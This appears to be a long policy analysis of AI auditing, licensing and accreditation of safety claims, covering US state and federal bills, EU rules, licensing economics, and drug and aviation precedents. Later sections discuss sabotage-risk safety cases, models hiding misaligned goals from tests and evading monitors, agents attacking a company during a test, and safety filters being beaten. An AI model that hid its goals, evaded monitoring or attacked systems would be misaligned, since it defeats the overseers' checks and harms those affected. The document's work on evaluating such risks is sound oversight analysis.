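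The audits are due to begin in 2028 and apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any important deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

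These arrangements for access and disclosure are better than California's. But the law includes only a brief test of auditors' competence, and it relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors mostly lack the kind of standards that accountants have. A firm could therefore be qualified to check a developer's compliance but not whether the developer's tests work.

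The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled he would sign it. In November Ziosi and colleagues listed Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 had inspired a similar framework.

TechNet warned that developers could face conflicting rules as states adopt different schemes, citing an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The concern is reasonable for paperwork, since writing several versions of the same report benefits nobody. But nobody yet knows which audit methods work, so some variation could be useful if someone compares the results.

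### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set rules for their competence and conflicts of interest, and discipline any that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and attempts to reduce risks were adequate.

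A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would need to go beyond the Illinois compliance audit and decide whether a safety practice was good enough, even where researchers have not tested it.

The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, the ban could cover the state audit laws just as they took effect. Congress had not passed such a law by November 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that the votes to override a presidential veto would be hard to find.

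A licensing centre would also need money and independence. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the existing federal AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

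Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and funding. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. A centre in that position might license auditors who are independent of AI companies but not of the administration.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) uses notified bodies, as EU law on medical devices does. A notified body's staff must be competent and independent of the companies it assesses. If the body is not satisfied with a company's tests of its system, it must run adequate tests itself.

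This requirement is stronger than the one TÜV Rheinland had to meet when it assessed PIP's breast implants. But the AI Act requires a notified body only for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, and lets the makers of most others assess themselves. A company can usually choose its notified body and pays the fees, as PIP did. The EU has also postponed the main obligations on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

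The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more relevant for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must normally bring in "adequately qualified" outside evaluators, who need expertise in the risk in question, experience of evaluating models and good information security. The evaluators must also agree to protect confidential information.

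A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is correct for the test), external validity (the result tells us something about the model's behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others get the same result when they repeat the test). This is the closest any of these schemes comes to requiring proof that a method works. But the code doesn't set a maximum error rate, and the developer initially judges whether an evaluator is qualified.

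| Scheme | Does the developer need an outside assessment? | Test of the assessor | Proof that methods work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | None for entry to the register | Auditor describes the basis for any claims it makes |
| California, SB 813 | No | Expertise and independence | Applicant states its methods |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Brief | None specified |
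| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | A federal licence | Left to the federal centre |
| EU AI Act | For some high-risk systems | Designation by a national government | Notified body runs tests if the company's are inadequate |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions, for signatories | Expertise, experience and security | Evaluations must be valid and reproducible, with no set error rate |

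### Who pays the auditor

Both California laws let auditors take fees from the companies they assess. SB 813 forbids an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 25 percentage points. The report would cost the auditor $250,000 in expected income over the next year, even though its current fee is fixed. Because there are few frontier developers, an auditor that loses one client could also lose a large part of its market.

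Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators were "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with developers so that they could continue working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. If that is still true, public funding alone would not free auditors from pressure by developers, because evaluators also need access and a developer can give less of it to a critic. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that outside audits depend on data and computing power that private companies largely control. Auditors probably need a legal right to access as well as independent funding.

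The field is also small, so people often move between developers, government and the organisations that study them. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball OpenAI, and Michael Chen the California Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses all three moves, and they are not evidence of dishonesty. But auditors may hesitate to criticise the companies they audit if those companies are also their best future employers.

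A strict ban on such moves would make qualified auditors harder to find, because few people outside the developers know how frontier models work. The year-long ban that legislators removed from AB 1405 seems like a reasonable compromise, at least for people who lead audits.

The policy framework Anthropic released in June 2026 proposed that government fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared funding pool, so that they would not depend on any one developer. It also proposed exploring licences for evaluators. Under the framework, an evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish a review, including any concerns about the developer's behaviour.

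The pool resembles the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. But in Gujarat the researchers also assigned the auditors, while Anthropic's framework would have each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator. If developers can choose their evaluators, they can still favour lenient ones.

### Voluntary pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

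Embedding evaluators inside AI companies could help considerably with access. An embedded evaluator can see models before release, question staff and notice when a team skips a test. Embedding could also make it harder for evaluators to stay independent, since they would spend every day with the people whose work they are judging and would need their cooperation. Financial regulators who place examiners inside large banks face the same difficulty.

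On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Donald Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These pledges may still produce useful evidence, before any of the laws take full effect, about how much access evaluators need and what they find when they get it. But a pledge is weakest when an evaluator's findings would delay an important release, because the company then has the most to gain from ignoring the pledge. AB 1405 relies less on goodwill, although it regulates auditors and does not require developers to hire one.

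### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026 California Governor Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. The Government Operations Agency had consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout their training, development and deployment. The proposals also include emergency powers to shut down dangerous models.

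IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would also have to turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Reporting to regulators would help with one weakness of AB 1405, which doesn't require a damaging report to go to anyone except the developer.

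The agency also recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting developers hire their own. This change has some of the best evidence of those available, although the Gujarat experiment tested it only as part of a package. The proposals seem to assume that developers would still pay auditors, since they include a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Payment by developers would matter much less if the state set the fee and collected it centrally.

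IVOs would have to do the hardest scientific work, which is turning a standard into a test. If the state required that a model not give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, an IVO would have to choose the tasks, the people or AI systems to attempt them, and the result that counted as a failure. Two licensed IVOs could make different choices and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. If officials assigned IVOs at random, a developer could not choose the one with the easier test, but the verdict would depend partly on chance.

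These recommendations are not binding, and most need new legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he does not mention licensing auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

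## Should AI developers need a licence?

The laws and bills described so far mostly regulate auditors, or make developers publish their plans and let someone check them. A licence for developers would go further, because a company without one could not legally train or release its models. Governments could license three quite different things, though people often treat them as a single idea called "licensing AI".

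| | Who needs permission | To do what | Closest precedent | What the licensor has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development licence | The developer | Train models above a threshold of computing power or capability | Permits to hold dangerous germs | Whether the company is secure and well run |
| Release approval | The developer, for each model | Make that model widely available | Certification of a new aircraft type | Whether the model is safe enough |
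| Overseer's licence | A private testing or regulatory body | Assess or supervise developers | EU notified bodies for medical devices | Whether the overseer's methods work |

### From Altman to Amodei

People have mixed up these proposals since licensing first came up in Congress. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". He also spoke of licensing any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, which sounds more like a development licence. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of new drugs.

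Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguished licences for development from licences for release. It said that release approval might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers often use new models internally first. A development licence could require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each large training run. American law already requires a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and it requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs to register and accept inspections. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the paper's point, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test and a rule that covered only releases would not have applied.

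They did not want licences straight away, though. In 2023 they thought licensing would burden developers out of proportion to the risks, and would be justified only for the most dangerous activities and only if other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate.

By June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Large models would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Either a public agency or authorised private bodies could do the testing, so the proposal could combine government approval of releases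 with licences for private testers.

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. The main option in Anthropic's (2026) framework is less like aircraft certification than the comparison implies, because a developer would not need approval in advance. An agency could step in only if the required reports or outside evaluation were missing, the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or the assessment itself found a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own judgement of the risk, and another would make it go to court.

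These limits would make it harder for politicians to punish companies they dislike. But the agency's power to block a model would then depend almost entirely on the outside tests. If the tests missed a danger, the agency might have no legal grounds to act, even if its own scientists were worried.

Governments can also restrict models without a licensing law. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. A licensing law could therefore limit the government's existing powers as well as create new ones.

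OpenAI published its federal framework eight days before Anthropic published its own. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan would not be able to block a release, and most of the thresholds and assessors the plan relies on do not exist yet. The plan seems weaker than the licence Altman described to the Senate.

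The Great American AI Act, a federal draft bill, would license IVOs but not developers. Developers would instead face penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the bill covers.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom California consulted on its November proposals, and Jack Clark of Anthropic make the fullest case for licensing overseers. They first made it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in later versions. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that officials can't write technical rules fast enough and that industry standards bodies end up deciding questions of value that voters should control.

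In their model, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, which writes the detailed rules, builds tools to monitor compliance and may collect fines. Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator that misses the target, which should stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

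They apply this to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would decide which firms' tests justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to help make such weapons. The experts would at first use their own judgement of what "high confidence" means, then add more specific measures as they learned from the firms' work.

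Cars crash often enough for a government to compare regulators by accident rates, but an AI catastrophe would be rare, and even one would be too many. Suppose a private regulator oversees five models a year for ten years without a catastrophe. By the formula used for examiners' errors, the upper 95% bound on the risk is still 5.8% per model per year, so the regulator could be doing a terrible job despite its perfect record.

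Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could also stress-test private regulators, for example by attacking the systems they supervise. That would give more information than waiting for disasters. But governments would then be back to judging methods, and they would need technical skill, when the reason for using private regulators was that governments lacked it.

Developers would also choose and pay their regulators, as issuers did with credit rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the threat of revoking a regulator's licence, and would perhaps limit each regulator's market share so that the government could close one without too much disruption. But only a handful of frontier developers probably would not provide enough business to support several good regulators. As another remedy, Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning and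 assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

### What economists say about minimum standards

The standard economic argument for licensing comes from Hayne Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*. If buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they pay only for average quality. The best sellers then leave because the price is too low, which lowers average quality and drives out more good sellers.

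A minimum standard can help, as a simple example shows. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller wants at least $1 per point of quality, and buyers value each point at $1.50. At a price of $100 everyone would sell, but average quality would be 50, which is worth only $75 to a buyer. At $75 the best quarter of sellers leave and average quality falls to 37.5. The price then keeps falling and more sellers leave, until the market collapses. If the law excludes everyone below 33.3, average quality rises to 66.7, which is worth $100, so everyone above the minimum can sell.

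Leland thought such standards would help most where buyers care a lot about quality, will pay for the service even at high prices, and place little value on a low-quality version, and where better quality costs little to provide. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard may set it wrong, most likely too high. In the example, raising the minimum from 33.3 to 60 would raise the price to $120. About 60% of the licensed sellers would gain and could outvote the rest, but the total benefit from trade would fall by 28%.

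A strict safety rule would cost even the leading AI developers money, so they may prefer a standard that is easy to meet but requires a lot of paperwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This suggests that standards are at least as likely to be too low as too high, though it doesn't prove that companies wrote the rules to suit themselves.

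The theory also assumes that officials can measure quality. If they licensed bad sellers as often as good ones, average quality would stay the same, and good sellers would still leave the market.

Milton Friedman opposed licensing even when officials could measure quality. He argued that certification gives customers the same information and leaves them free to hire someone cheaper, while producers usually take over licensing boards and use them to keep out competitors. But he recognised that the argument is different when harm falls on people who never agreed to the deal, such as those infected in an epidemic started by an incompetent doctor. A frontier model that helps someone make a biological weapon would cause similar harm. Certification can't protect the victims, since most of them would not be the customers it informs.

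### Licensing without a proven standard

The most serious objection to licensing AI developers is that there is no validated standard to judge them against. No AI safety practice yet has foundational validity for current models, so an official deciding whether to approve a release would have to rely on tests with unknown error rates.

One reply is that even a poor test can be worth using if the harm is large enough. Suppose 5 in 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 70% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. For every 100 models, blocking those flagged would stop 3.5 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. The test is worth using if releasing a dangerous model does more than 5.4 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.

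But the test would still let through 1.5 dangerous models, along with 76 harmless ones. If releasing a dangerous model is more than about 51 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the government would do better to block every model. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions may well put the ratio above 51, and should then see a licence based on this test as too permissive.

These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. A government could therefore defend release approval, a temporary ban or no licence at all, depending on what it assumed about the tests. This is an objection to any release approval, however well designed, until researchers measure how often the tests are wrong. It is a much weaker objection to a development licence, because inspectors can already check many security measures.

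A measurable standard may not be a good one either. Under a Chinese standard for generative AI that Hadfield and Clark describe, a model must refuse at least 95% of test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so it could pass while answering 25 of 500 forbidden questions. The rule is clear and easy to enforce, but Hadfield and Clark note that its effect on the systems' quality is unknown.

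### Provisional licences and cancer drugs

Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence could be provisional. The government would approve a model on the available evidence, require better studies and withdraw the licence if the results were bad. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something similar for models with no known severe risk but a lot of uncertainty. Developers would restrict and monitor such a model for perhaps 12 months, and it could then be classed as safe if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared.

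American drug regulators have decades of experience with provisional approval. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect measure, such as whether tumours shrink. The company must then run trials to confirm that patients benefit.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in the medical journal *JAMA*, tracked cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval, counting each approved use of a drug separately. They had more than five years of follow-up for the 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017.

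- Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%).
- The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval.
- Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10 (22%).
- The other 7 (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. The FDA often accepted another indirect measure, such as the time before the cancer grew. Some of these drugs may still help patients despite the lack of proof, and a dying patient may reasonably want a drug before anyone is sure that it works. Failed uses are also being withdrawn sooner. The typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the decade Liu and colleagues studied.

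But even in 3.6 years, a developer may have replaced a model several times, so the confirmatory study would describe a product that few people use. AI regulators would also have to rely on an endpoint less certain than survival.

A year of monitoring without clear evidence of harm may also mean only that nobody looked hard enough. It would be better for the licence to expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, unless the developer had produced the agreed evidence. The developer would then lose money by delaying, whereas a drug company can keep selling its product while it delays. Congress moved in this direction in 2022, when it let the FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way before granting accelerated approval. The record of cancer drugs is therefore mainly evidence against provisional licences without a firm deadline, though a deadline helps only if someone knows how to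 run the study needed.

### Rules that freeze weak practices

A licence could also lock in today's practices. Amodei writes, from experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, that a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95% of the effort to unimportant items while omitting some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its policy in weeks, but a legislature may take years to correct a law.

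Legislators can reduce this problem by leaving the details to a body that updates them. The Alliance for Secure AI made this argument to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection when it supported the standards commission that legislators later dropped. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers its rules cover. These ideas are sensible, and they turn the objection into a question of how to write the law. An agency would also have to remove requirements, which is harder than adding them because any official who removes a safety rule risks being blamed for the next accident.

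### Incumbents, small firms and open models

When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its position. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in revenue, and studies of other occupations have found that stricter licensing can raise prices without improving quality. But a company can also benefit from a good rule, so its motive doesn't settle whether the rule is right.

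Most recent proposals try to protect small firms with a threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The federal draft also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, and according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it would exempt start-ups, open-source developers and organisations with few resources from its transparency reporting.

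Exempting small companies protects competition but somewhat weakens safety. Training a model of a given ability tends to get cheaper, so a small company might eventually build something dangerous and remain exempt. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests moving later to thresholds based on capability. Such a threshold would cover more small firms, and regulators would need a reliable capability test to decide who needs a licence. Governments could subsidise compliance, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, but any licence would probably still give large firms some advantage.

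Licensing is harder for open models because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take back the copies. A power to reverse a release is therefore close to useless, and a provisional licence would in effect be permanent. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers not release models openly until doing so appears safe enough. This is consistent, but it means asking much more of open developers than of those who keep control of their models, and open developers are often the ones who let outside researchers study how models work.

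The complaint about small firms mostly concerns where a government sets the licensing threshold, while the one about open models applies to any release approval that relies on withdrawal. A national licence also can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model that people can download anywhere.

### False comfort and the Boeing 737 MAX

A licence may also make people less careful. Customers may stop asking questions once the government has approved a product, even though the regulator may have relied on the company's own account of it. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, are a good test of this worry because the regulator that Amodei takes as his model had approved the aircraft.

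The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, and it delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to employees paid by Boeing. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both 737 MAX crashes.

Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that its MCAS software could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at lower speeds. Several FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials responsible for pilot training did not know how powerful it had become.

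A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than regulators in China and Europe did.

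Outside evaluators would avoid part of this problem, because the developer would not employ them. They could still miss a change that the developer considered minor. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer must publish a new system card when one of its models is materially more capable than the earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. The developer would presumably decide first what counts as "material", and Boeing got a very similar judgement wrong. A licence should instead list the changes that trigger a new review, such as giving a model new tools or loosening a filter.

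Flying is still extremely safe, as defenders of aircraft certification can fairly point out. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and accident investigators publish what they find. But that safety record also depends on things AI lacks. Aviation has a demanding numerical standard, under which a failure that could destroy an aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can often test components separately, and they learn from millions of flights a year. Boeing failed mainly by applying a good standard to the wrong facts, whereas an AI regulator with the FAA's powers would not yet have a comparable standard to apply.

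The crashes are therefore an argument against careless delegation more than against licences in general. Any licence will still give some false comfort, because few people read its conditions. Legislators can at least keep other pressures on developers. Anthropic, for example, proposes that compliance should not protect a company from being sued.

### What a licence could require now

The objections are strongest against release approval, because it depends on judging whether a model is safe. Overseers' licences have much the same weakness, since a government has to judge the overseer's tests instead. A development licence could avoid much of this weakness by covering only things that inspectors can check. Its conditions might include isolated test environments, security against theft, prompt reports of incidents and access for outside researchers to measure how well the developer's tests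 work.

This would be worth having even though it would not show that any model was safe. The government could keep a separate emergency power to block a release when there is specific evidence of danger, with quick court review. The government would also need enough skilled inspectors. The federal draft would help, since Trahan's office says it would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre, several times its present budget.

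Perhaps the government should call the licence a security permit, because many people will assume that somebody has shown a "licensed" AI developer's models to be safe.

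## Could an accreditor grade AI developers' safety claims?

An outside assessor has already graded one developer's safety claims. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades the information and the rigour of the reasoning behind each of 15 of the company's claims, and records whether METR agreed.

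Of the 15 claims, METR agreed with 10, mostly agreed with 4, and marked one "uncertain". The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 7 of the claims, including the main conclusion, although it agreed with that conclusion.

Grading safety claims is feasible, but METR's grades are its judgements of Anthropic's arguments, and nobody had measured the error rates of most of the tests those arguments relied on. The specialists who graded drugs in the 1960s often had to rely on judgement in the same way.

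### Safety cases

To grade a broad claim such as "this model is safe", an assessor first has to break it into smaller ones. A safety case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

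Anthropic published a pilot report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four smaller claims support that one, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and the results of alignment tests. An accreditor could grade each claim separately, and readers could see which ones the conclusion depends on.

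Laying out the claims separately can make them look more independent than they are. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its model has hidden misalignment and a 20% chance that its monitoring would miss it. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of misalignment that the monitoring misses. But a model that has hidden its goals from the tests is probably also good at evading the monitor. If the monitor would miss 80% of such models, the chance rises to 4%.

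Safety cases also fail when their writers start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

AI developers release models so often that they tend to update an old safety argument instead of writing a new one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic doing this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company accepted that the model's greater ability to act covertly weakened parts of its August argument, but thought the conclusions still held. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but he worried that a developer could approve one small change after another until the argument no longer worked. An accreditor could guard against this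 by regrading the whole argument at fixed intervals.

### Seven criteria

The schemes in medicine, psychotherapy and forensic science suggest seven criteria for grading a safety claim.

- **Specified practice.** The developer describes what it did precisely enough for someone else to repeat it.
- **Measured outcome.** The study measures the harm people care about, or something known to track it.
- **Comparison.** There is evidence of what would have happened without the practice.
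- **Independent replication.** People with no stake in the result have repeated the study.
- **Known error rate.** Researchers have counted wrong answers on cases where they knew the right one.
- **Realistic conditions.** The test resembles the situation in which people will rely on the result.
- **Evidence on components.** Studies show which part does the work, so that nobody certifies a purple hat.

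The table gives a rough rating of four claims that developers make, in one form or another, in their system cards and frameworks.

| Criterion | "We followed our framework" | "The model is below this capability threshold" | "Our safeguards prevent biological misuse" | "Misalignment risk is low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified practice | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Measured outcome | Yes, for steps taken | Partly | Yes, for attacks blocked | No |
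| Comparison | Not needed to check compliance | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Independent replication | Possible with the records | Rare | Partial | Rare |
| Known error rate | No | No | Only for attacks already tried | No |
| Realistic conditions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
| Evidence on components | No | Little | Little | Little |

### "We followed our framework"

An accreditor with access to the records could certify most of this claim today, because it is a compliance claim. The certificate would have to name the framework, since a developer may have more than one. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote for itself, and a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the second covers its duties under regimes such as California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. In criticisms summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic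 Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework weaker and said that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

The certificate should also name the version of the developer's rules that the accreditor used. Anthropic's August report, for example, describes updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer that rewrites a rule and then follows it can truthfully claim to have complied, so the accreditor should use the version in force when testing began and list any later changes.

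A simple pass could also conceal lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a case from the August report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Whether such a case breaks a rule depends on how the developer worded the rule, so a list of exceptions would be more useful to readers than a pass.

The accreditor could not certify that following the framework makes a catastrophe less likely. The company's leaders could test this with a drill, in which they put a model with a known dangerous ability through the normal release process, without warning the staff who run the tests, and see whether the process stops it. Repeating the drill with different models and abilities would give an error rate for the framework as a whole. No developer seems to have published a drill like this.

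### "The model is below this capability threshold"

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger protections. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

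Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its recent models as if they had and applies the protections. This is a good default because the company no longer has to prove a doubtful claim.

Anthropic claims that its models fall short of the CB-2 threshold, although its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes that judgement as held "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model on hard biological problems and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, and asked what score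 would have shown that it had.

An accreditor could certify that these were the results and that Anthropic tested a stated version of the model, but it could certify the conclusion only if a pass mark had been set in advance.

An accreditor can't tell whether a developer has crossed a numerical threshold if the evidence is too imprecise. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is crossed if AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted its model of progress 100 times, 32 of the estimates were 2 or more. These figures don't show whether the threshold had been crossed.

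Outside assessors had reached a similar view of earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, because its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. A developer can therefore change its claim about a threshold within a day, without testing the model again.

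An accreditor could avoid much of this by certifying a model as below a threshold only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that threshold. Under that rule, Mythos 5.2 would have been graded "insufficient evidence".

Better studies could narrow the interval. In the randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices, only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks. A new trial would need roughly 360 people in each group, nearly five times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers would also have to measure how often capability tests miss an ability by running them on models known to have it.

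### "Our safeguards prevent biological misuse"

No accreditor should certify that filters "prevent" misuse, since people have beaten similar filters. Anthropic more cautiously describes the remaining catastrophic risk for Opus 5 as low but not negligible. An accreditor could certify a narrower claim, such as "the filters blocked 99% of these attacks and 1% of these harmless requests in October, on this version".

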